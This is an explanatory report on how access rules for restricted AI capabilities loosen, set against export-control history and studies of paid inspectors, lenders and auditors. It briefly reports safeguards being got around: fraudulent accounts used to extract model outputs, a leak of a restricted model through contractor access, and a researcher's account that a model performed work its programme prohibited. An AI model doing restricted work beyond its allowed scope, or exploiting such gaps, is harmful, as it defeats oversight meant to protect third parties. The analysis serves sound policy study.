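# How Eligibility Rules for Restricted AI Capabilities Loosen Under Commercial Pressure

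## What an eligibility rule for an AI capability is, and how it can loosen

An eligibility rule for an AI capability sets out who may use a particular ability of an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of what their models can do to anyone with an account. They restrict a few abilities, chiefly finding and exploiting software flaws and advanced help with biology, to customers who meet stated conditions. Each condition is an eligibility criterion, such as a verified identity, a type of employer, or a declared use. The rule and the checks that enforce it together make up an access restriction.

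These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone planning to help a virus evade immunity could type the same words. A filter that checks only the words has to refuse both or answer both, so companies look for information about the person asking.

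OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how the help a customer receives depends on their level of access. In its example, a security tester wants to confirm that a repair works and asks for attack code against a publicly known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model refuses and offers safer help, such as a script that checks for affected versions. For a customer approved under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the same model writes the attack code and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The tester then asks to run the attack on a live machine. GPT-5.5 declines even for approved customers, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger verification, builds the live attack and tries it on a test service. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it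 to be much more capable, so customers who qualify mostly gain permission rather than a more capable model.

That is a vendor's own showcase, but customers describe the same thing. The one-person research practice AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude to help explain a piece of malware and got a refusal with a link to an application form. The researcher applied at noon, received approval at 3:27 that afternoon, and then got an answer to the same question.

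### The parts of an access restriction

Someone first has to define the restricted capability. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems; and benign work, such as debugging. Access programmes mainly cover high-risk dual use. Prohibited uses stay blocked for ordinary applicants too, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

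The written criteria come next. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has developers write a policy on intended uses before they vet anybody, because a reviewer needs something to compare an applicant with. Larger programmes divide permission into levels called access tiers, each with its own criteria and allowed uses.

Providers use checks to verify that an applicant meets the criteria. Most derive from the know-your-customer (KYC) process at banks, which verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before and during service. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government ID and signals about the health of their device. The same list of criteria can include some that are checked against documents and others that rest on the applicant's word. Anthropic asks individuals for photo identification,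 but on points such as staff background checks it asks organisations to attest that they comply, according to *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its scheme for security professionals.

Approval then changes the settings of the safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those in restricted categories. Anthropic also builds in what it calls a safety margin: the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The company can widen or narrow this margin for everyone without changing the eligibility criteria.

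An eligibility rule also covers monitoring after approval. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data by default, so that it can look for misuse. The last part of the rule covers removing access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI returns members to the standard level if they do not adopt stronger account security.

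Any one of these parts can fail while the others work. The security researcher Helton joined Anthropic's programme in April 2026, within weeks of its launch. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), he reported that Claude would still do work that the programme's rules prohibit, and that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's account from an early stage, but it shows why the written criteria alone are a poor guide to how strict a restriction is.

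### Six ways a restriction loosens

An eligibility rule can loosen if its owner rewrites the text, or if checks weaken while the text stays the same. A fixed number in the rule can become outdated, and exceptions can accumulate. People can also get the capability by another route, such as a partner's product, or the definition of what counts as restricted can change.

Rewriting a rule is the easiest kind of loosening to document, provided somebody kept the old version. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* instructed customers to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work and not to serve their own customers from it. By the end of November, OpenAI had renamed the scheme Daybreak and, according to the successor page, let companies that serve customers switch on access for internal-only projects inside their existing accounts. Restricted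 use was now separated from ordinary use by project rather than by account. The change came with new project-level controls, which may well justify it. But the page shows only the date of its last update, not what changed. Anthropic's help page documents its changes better, with a dated note that a single level of access became three on 6 October 2026.

A company can loosen an eligibility rule without changing its text by checking applicants less carefully. Checks can also be too weak from the start. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI laboratories obtained more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic then strengthened verification for the kinds of account that fraudsters exploited most, including those for security research programmes.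 The earlier checks were too weak to enforce the rule, but there is no sign that anyone had relaxed them. A backlog of applications could lead a company to relax its checks. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its basic security tier in two days, and says that reviews for the next tier are running late because of high demand. A company can clear a backlog by hiring reviewers or by examining each application less closely, and the published criteria would stay the same in both cases.

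A fixed numerical limit can become stricter or looser without anyone changing it. A limit on computing speed that covers only supercomputers in one decade covers office machines in the next, and officials then come under pressure to raise it. A limit can also become looser. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users per organisation in one of its tiers, but if each user runs ten times as many copies of a model next year, the volume of restricted work will be ten times larger under the same cap. This is passive drift, in which a rule loosens because circumstances change while its wording stays the same.

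Exceptions are harder to track because companies seldom publish how many they grant. OpenAI limits its higher tier, Daybreak Red, to organisations, but says some individuals may have access as an exception. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, only those organisations can currently join the security programme, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic requires by default.

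People can also gain access to a capability through another company's product. An approved security firm may use Claude on behalf of its clients if Anthropic accepts the service and the clients never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept products in which clients write their own prompts. If it did, only the firm would have vetted the people writing the prompts, so the restriction would be only as strict as the firm's checks.

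The boundary itself can move, and at Anthropic it can do so without anyone editing the rule. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which Anthropic defines as finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. When a rival releases a better model, some of that work no longer meets the definition. The definition therefore includes the availability argument, the claim that a restriction may be relaxed because a similar product is available elsewhere. Anthropic reasons that once attackers can find a flaw with another tool, blocking Fable 5 mainly hampers the people who would fix it. This reasoning is hard to fault for one company considering one flaw, as long as the rival product really is as good and open to anyone. Across an industry, it can become circular. If two companies both define restricted work by what the other sells, each release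 gives the other company a reason to loosen its restrictions, and neither has to show that the risk has fallen.

### Announced or unannounced, justified or not

An unannounced change is one that the rule's owner makes to a criterion, a check or a boundary without telling the people who rely on it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with developing frontier language models without notifying the user. After criticism, the company made the safeguard visible and apologised. In an explanation that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. This safeguard tightened a boundary, but a company could use the same method to loosen one just as quietly. A company can reasonably keep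 a classifier's exact settings secret, since publishing them helps people get around them, but that does not justify hiding the fact that an eligibility criterion has changed.

Erosion means loosening that is not matched by lower risk or better safeguards. A company can announce erosion publicly or make a sound improvement without telling anyone, so whether a change was announced does not show whether it was justified. Four questions help to sort the cases, and they apply equally well to an old export rule and an AI model: what changed, who was told, what reason was given, and what evidence supported it.

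Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) answers all four better than most announcements. The company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it moved the classifier boundary to let everyday health and teaching questions through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. It announced the change in a dated post, giving as its reason the large number of harmless questions the first version caught. For evidence, it described rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, and it reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. That figure measures convenience. On safety, the post says Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no number. The account supports calling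 this a justified widening, but outsiders have to take the safety claim, which matters more, on trust.

OpenAI has said it expects access to broaden as identity verification, limits on approved use and monitoring for misuse improve. Readers can test each later expansion by checking which of these safeguards had improved beforehand.

### An invented example: growth under an unchanged rule

A restriction can become riskier even if none of its parts gets worse. The following figures are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that

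expected bad actors admitted = applicants × malicious share × miss rate,

where the malicious share is the fraction of applicants who intend harm, and the miss rate is the fraction of those whom the checks fail to catch.

| Applicants | Malicious share | Miss rate | Expected bad actors admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 20 |

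With 200 applicants, the chance of admitting at least one malicious customer is about 1 per cent. With 100,000 applicants, it is above 99 per cent under the same criteria and checks. A manager watching the programme's error rate would see no change, because roughly one approved customer in 20,000 is malicious in both cases. To keep the expected number of malicious customers admitted at 0.01 with 100,000 applicants, the checks would have to miss only 1 malicious applicant in 10,000, a miss rate 500 times lower than before. If the extra volume instead pushes the miss rate up to 20 per cent, the expected number rises from 5 to 20.

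Real programmes have grown in this direction, though nobody outside them knows their miss rates. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 OpenAI was describing an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. On its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The malicious share is also likely to change. The first users are often trusted testers, people or organisations that the developer selects to use a model before others can, whereas an open application form also draws people whom no one selected.

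The formula omits stolen accounts and insiders. Stolen accounts are the reason OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins from members who use its most permissive models. On insiders, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a small group on a private Discord chat reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model on the day it was announced, partly through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor. David Lindner, a security chief quoted in the article, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the roughly 40 approved companies probably had access. A count of approved organisations would have missed most of that exposure. The formula also gives every bad actor the same weight, although one who attacks a power grid does far more damage than one who defaces a website.

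It also leaves out benefits, which can be large. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the big US firms that received Mythos early under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The number of software flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms without access, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. However, Anthropic had hand-picked those firms, so the result is better evidence about careful early access than about what the hundred-thousandth applicant would add.

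### Who gains from an extra approval

A company that approves one more customer keeps the revenue, but if the approval was a mistake, most of the harm falls on the people whose hospital or bank the customer attacks. In the same invented example, one approved customer in 20,000 is malicious and causes 100 million dollars of damage, so the expected damage per approval is 5,000 dollars. If the seller bears 5 per cent of that through lawsuits and lost reputation, its expected loss is 250 dollars, and it profits from approving any customer who brings in more than that. It would therefore profit from approving a customer worth 1,000 dollars, even though the total expected damage is five times the revenue.

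Contracts can lower the seller's share further. The participant terms in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of its application page (the terms are in English), require most customers to cover third-party claims that arise from use that breaks the rules. The terms also let OpenAI cut off a customer without a refund, which gives it a strong tool against misuse it notices.

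Companies also hear more about wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. Customers who are wrongly refused complain at once and by name. When Fable 5 came out, SC Media quoted the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team as saying that it rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, and Anthropic described the guardrails as stricter than ideal. A wrongly approved customer has reason to keep quiet, so the company may never learn of the mistake.

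None of this proves that sellers approve too many people. Most of the benefit of an approval goes to others, such as everyone who runs software that an approved tester helped to repair, and this pushes the seller towards approving too few. Reputation matters more to a company that sells itself as careful. A law that made AI developers answer for their customers' crimes, as Helton notes US law came to do with banks, would also change the seller's incentives. OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. The argument gives reason to expect pressure towards approving more people, strongest where rivals compete for the same customers and harm is hard to trace back to an approval. Economists have measured how far paid inspectors, lenders and auditors give way to such pressure.

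## Export limits on computers, encryption, satellite images and AI chips, from the 1990s to 2026

Between 1992 and 2002, the US government repeatedly raised the speed above which it vetted foreign buyers of American computers. These changes are unusually well documented because Congress began requiring the President to justify each one in writing and had its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), check the justifications.

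Fast computers are dual-use because the same machine can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. The Commerce Department rated them in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which doesn't measure how quickly a computer runs a particular program. Exporters needed a licence for computers rated above a set level, so officials looked at the customer before the sale.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

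*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) begins the sequence in 1992, when the Commerce Department set the control threshold at 195 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in tier 1 needed no licence, while tier 4 countries, including Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total ban. Most of the later argument was about tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

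| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Most foreign buyers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
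| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), the Commerce office that ran the controls, brought the last level into force on 3 March 2002. It was 974 times the first, but part of the rise only kept pace with ordinary computers. In *Export Controls*, Senate testimony for GAO, Westin (2001) rated a desktop PC with a 1.13-gigahertz processor at 2,637 MTOPS, more than 13 times the 1992 limit. If the government had kept that limit, ordinary office computers would have needed export licenses.

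The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), published that August, also removed the distinction between civilian and military buyers in tier 3 as an eligibility criterion. The stated reason was that machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS were widely available commercially. That supports dropping the criterion only if tier 3 militaries could have bought such machines elsewhere.

### The manufacturers' case

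Manufacturers argued for higher limits partly because mainstream products were overtaking the existing ones. Figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) support this. By October 1999 a single AMD Athlon chip ran at 2,130 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers, and a computer with eight Intel processors reached 8,983, above the civilian limit of 7,000. The new civilian limit of 12,300 was just above the 12,251 that Intel expected from an eight-processor machine due in July 2000. The close match suggests that product plans influenced the number more than any study of weapons design did.

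McLoughlin and Fergusson report that industry groups also told Congress that customers whom American firms had to refuse would buy comparable machines from foreign competitors. US export law defined this "foreign availability" strictly. A source outside the United States had to offer goods of comparable quality, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Commerce Department dismissed the legal standard as a leftover from the Cold War and preferred a looser one, "worldwide availability", which counts American exports. The Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase in the export limit concluded that American-made technology of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS was already available everywhere, and it assumed that officials could no longer control a computer model after two years on open sale. On that reasoning,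 permitting sales today gives a government grounds to permit faster machines two years later, even if there are no foreign manufacturers.

### Report to Congress, then wait

After the 1996 change, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian or military. GAO pointed out that the answer sometimes depended on information only the government had. Exporters sent several machines to both countries without licenses, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

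Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. To raise the notification level, the President had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to address whether other countries supplied computers between the old and new levels, all militarily significant uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security.

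The wait applied to the notification level. Presidents could still raise the licensing level for civilian buyers immediately, as Clinton did in July 1999. In U.S. Congress' *HR 3680*, Representatives Dreier and Lofgren proposed cutting the 180 days to 30, and in October 2000 Congress settled on 60. (McLoughlin and Fergusson give the earlier period as 120 days, which was the wait for removing a country from tier 3.)

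The shorter wait left auditors little time to respond before a change took effect. Clinton reported the July 1999 changes to Congress that month, and GAO published its criticism in November, two months before the new notification level took effect. GAO responded to the report of 30 August 2000 in December, again about two months ahead of the effective date. The next report went to Congress on 19 January 2001, Clinton's last full day in office, and *High Performance Computer Export*, a Commerce Department notice, gives 20 March as the effective date. Westin testified on 15 March, five days before. Under the old rule, Congress would have had until 18 July to consider her objections. GAO published its review of the 2002 increase in August of that year, five months after the new level took effect.

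### What the auditors found

GAO faulted the justification for every rise from 1996 to 2002. For the 1996 change, it found that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them, although its commission required it to. GAO then checked foreign suppliers itself and found three Japanese competitors, two of which reported no sales to tier 3, and one German and one British manufacturer that competed mainly within Europe. All three countries had export controls similar to the American ones. GAO's *Export Controls*, the summary of a companion report, adds that American manufacturers reported no tier 3 sales lost to foreign competitors.

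The evidence for the last increase in the limit was weaker still. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked the Commerce Department for a higher limit. Industry representatives said servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, running at about 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market in early 2002. The President's report named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a machine, according to its *Export Controls* (2002). Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

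The legally required analysis of military use was also inadequate. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that speed met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The case for the previous increase, to 85,000, had a similar gap. Westin noted that computers up to that speed could run all but four of the 194 militarily significant applications in a government-sponsored study.

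The Commerce Department disputed these findings and said its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded gaps but thought they did not matter, because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster and get the same power. GAO's earlier report, *Export Controls* (2000), gives this defence some support. It called the whole system ineffective because people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. But experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a single fast machine.

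Some of the increases were therefore better justified than others. The 195 limit was clearly obsolete. The August 2000 increase to 28,000 was probably defensible, since clusters already ran at more than twice that speed, but the President's report did not make this argument. The 85,000 level was based on clusters that the Defense Department did not expect until the end of 2001. The 190,000 level was based on a sales forecast that proved wrong within months.

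The government also gave up a working check. Between February 1998 and September 2000 exporters filed 3,764 completed notifications, and the Commerce Department required licence applications for 204 of them. Westin found that 165 of these applications did not end in an approved licence. Some were merely incomplete, so 165 is not a count of dangerous buyers, but it does show that officials stopped sales that would otherwise have gone ahead. From March 2001 the notification and licensing thresholds were both 85,000 MTOPS, so exports below that level no longer received routine review. Officials told GAO that they would rely more on vendors to know their customers. No better safeguard replaced the review, so this part of the change meets the definition of erosion.

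### Encryption keys

The case for relaxing encryption limits was stronger. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. From 1992 the US government let companies export mass-market software fairly freely if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Browser makers shipped 128-bit versions in the US and weaker versions abroad.

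At the end of 1996 the US government allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in less than three days with a machine that cost under 250,000 dollars. The government dropped the recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of that year. In January 2000 new rules let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time government review, except to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

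Foreign buyers did not need an American supplier to get strong encryption. PGP, a free encryption program with 128-bit keys, already circulated on the internet, and a competent programmer anywhere could implement a published method. A determined spy could therefore already get strong encryption in 1999. The export limit still had some effect, because most people did not look for strong encryption and many used whatever their software included, so weak export versions kept some of their messages readable. Foreign availability shows that the limit could not stop the spy, but it is little help in judging what intelligence agencies lose when strong encryption becomes the default.

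### Satellite images

American satellite operators need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. The licence can limit how sharp an image they may sell. Regulators measure sharpness by the width of ground that one pixel covers. Until 2014 the limit for ordinary customers was 50 centimetres.

The satellite company DigitalGlobe asked to sell sharper images, citing foreign competition. In June 2014 the Commerce Department let it sell 40-centimetre images immediately, and 25-centimetre images starting six months after its new satellite, WorldView-3, began operating. WorldView-3 could produce images of about 31 centimetres. The best foreign commercial satellites then offered about 50 centimetres, so competition could justify letting American firms match them, but not sell images twice as sharp. Aerial photographs were even sharper,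 but aircraft generally need permission to fly over another country.

NOAA's 2020 licensing rule sorts satellite systems into three tiers according to whether substantially the same images are available elsewhere. A system goes into the first tier, which has the lightest conditions, if buyers can already get such images from sources outside the Commerce Department's authority. If only other American licensees sell them, the system goes into the second tier, where the government can order the operator to limit its activities in a crisis. If nobody else sells them, the system goes into the third tier and may face additional temporary conditions. One American operator therefore cannot use another's sales to reach the lightest tier, a safeguard that the Commerce Department's "worldwide availability" lacked.

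### AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score was calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks the company was offering the A800, which kept the A100's computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

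The department closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and adding a measure of performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a 2,400 threshold in the new rule. The H20 was far less powerful than the H100, but its faster memory made it well suited to running trained models. The official score did not include memory speed, so, like MTOPS, it left out part of what made the product useful.

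In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department introduced case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score. The January rule also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States and required buyers to screen their own customers.

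Supporters of these sales argued that Chinese companies such as Huawei were catching up, and that exports would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. These claims are in tension, because if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, Chinese firms would have little reason to buy from Nvidia, and the control would cost Nvidia little. Strong demand for a restricted chip is therefore some evidence that the restriction still denies buyers something, though the evidence is imperfect because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 for its own reasons. The revenue shares also gave the government a direct financial interest in relaxing its own limits, which no President had in the computer cases.

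### When the availability argument holds

The argument for relaxing a control is sound when the control no longer denies anything to the people it targets. This requires a seller outside the control to offer them something about as good, now and in the quantity they need. The argument holds for the 195 MTOPS limit and nearly holds for 56-bit encryption. It fails for the 190,000 MTOPS limit, because nine of the ten named suppliers did not make the product and Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of that class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Even when the argument is sound, it justifies relaxing a limit only to the level that is actually available elsewhere.

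The argument becomes circular when sellers cite one another, as rival AI developers can. If each may only match what the other already sells, the level cannot rise until one of them exceeds it. It rises when sellers also count products they expect their rivals to release. Suppose two companies take turns, and each may sell something 10 per cent better than its rival's current best because the rival is expected to catch up soon. After ten turns the level is about 2.6 times where it started. The 85,000 and 190,000 levels both rested on forecasts of this kind. AI companies later wrote similar reasoning into safety frameworks that let them adjust their own requirements when a competitor releases a comparable system without matching safeguards.

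Governments can sometimes change what is available abroad by coordinating their export controls. The United States and Japan had coordinated their controls on supercomputers since 1984, and by 2002 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries, had agreed on a control threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. When the United States raised its own threshold to 190,000 without the other members' consent, theirs stayed at 28,000. GAO observed that this gave American exporters an advantage over foreign competitors, who still needed licences for machines that American firms could ship freely. State Department officials expected the move to make later agreements harder to reach.

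## What studies of paid inspectors, lenders and auditors found

Unlike the officials who raised American limits on computer exports in the 1990s, an AI company earns money from each extra approval. So do garages that test exhausts, mortgage lenders, and auditors whose clients choose and pay them. Researchers can study these trades more easily than AI access programmes because they can check the decisions afterwards, by measuring the pollution again or seeing whether the borrower repays.

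### Exhaust tests in New York

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to licensed private garages and sets the price at about 27 dollars around New York City and 11 dollars elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. Most of their money comes from repairs, and drivers whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, asked whether garages with more rivals nearby pass more cars. They used 28 million computerised tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

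Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, that amounts to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The study estimates that at least 39,000 more tests over the four years would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival that close.

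Garages with more rivals nearby might test different kinds of cars, so the authors looked at cases where competition should not affect pass rates. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police fleet, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals. Pass rates also did not rise for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose test is harder to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has rerun its self-checks. The rules allow two reset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. Among the older cars, each additional rival added 0.254 points to the pass rate, nearly three times the average effect.

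New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, although new garages with no rivals nearby were slightly stricter than average. Bennett and colleagues do not call the result definitively causal, because garages choose where to open, but fraud explains the whole pattern better than the other explanations they considered. The fraud persisted despite a fair amount of policing. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one per garage, and revoked 66 licences.

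### Mortgage lenders

In theory, competition could lead lenders to either loosen or tighten their standards. Applicants rejected by one lender apply to the next, so each lender in a crowded market may see a worse pool of applicants and have reason to tighten its standards. The same could happen with AI access if developers don't tell each other whom they have refused.

*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) examined more than 50 million mortgage applications in 387 US metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. The study followed each area over time and allowed for changes in incomes, unemployment and house prices. Subprime lenders, who serve riskier borrowers, refused about half of all applications. A large increase in the number of competitors (one standard deviation) cut their refusal rate by 3 percentage points but had no significant effect among prime lenders.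 Established subprime lenders also refused fewer people when newcomers took a larger share of local applications.

This evidence is weaker than the garage study. The authors warn against reading their estimates as causal, and a lower refusal rate does not by itself show poor screening and may even have been good for some borrowers. But missed payments later rose more sharply in areas where applications had grown fastest, which suggests poor screening. The estimated effect of growth in applications was also slightly larger than that of competition, at 4 points per standard deviation. The abstract of the 2012 journal version, Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven's *Credit booms and lending standards*, puts demand first and reports that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. A surge in applicants may therefore loosen checks even where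 no rival is competing for them.

Another source of pressure is the chance to pass the risk on. Many lenders sold their loans to investors, a process called securitisation, and so lost little if the borrower later defaulted. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008; journal version 2010) looked for the effect of securitisation at a credit score of 620. They argued that investors preferred loans to borrowers with at least that score. Someone who scores 621 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619, so any sharp difference in defaults should come from how lenders treated them.

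Their sample held more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which borrowers supplied little paperwork, investors held more than twice as many just above a score of 620 as just below. The loans just above should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was higher by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, against an average of 5 per cent. For loans with full paperwork, there was a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults. The authors concluded that lenders had skimped on gathering facts that investors could not see, such as how stable a borrower's income was.

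Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), dispute the explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had told lenders in the 1990s to examine applicants more closely below certain credit scores. Lenders who followed that advice would have examined applicants less closely at 620 and above, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. The first study's main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show that the share sold jumped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept, and found jumps in lending and defaults at the cut-offs but no matching jump in the share sold.

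Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied with data on both kinds of loan and again found an effect on subprime loans with little paperwork. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, maintained that the cut-offs cannot show what effect selling loans had. The missing jump is a serious problem for the original design, so the 10 to 25 per cent figure is poor evidence of that effect. Both sides agree that lenders screened applicants just above the line less carefully. A fixed criterion can have this effect on any reviewer, who may stop looking once an applicant passes it.

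### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. On paper, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while the work cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

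Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system over two years. Towards the end of the second year, they also had independent engineers check auditors' readings at plants that had stayed under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

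Working with the state regulator, the researchers had randomly divided 473 plants around two cities into two groups before the 2009 audits began. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed the auditor's position in several ways at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
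- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the pool paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution for plants in the reformed group, so the change in incentives must have altered their behaviour. Some cheating continued under the reform, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

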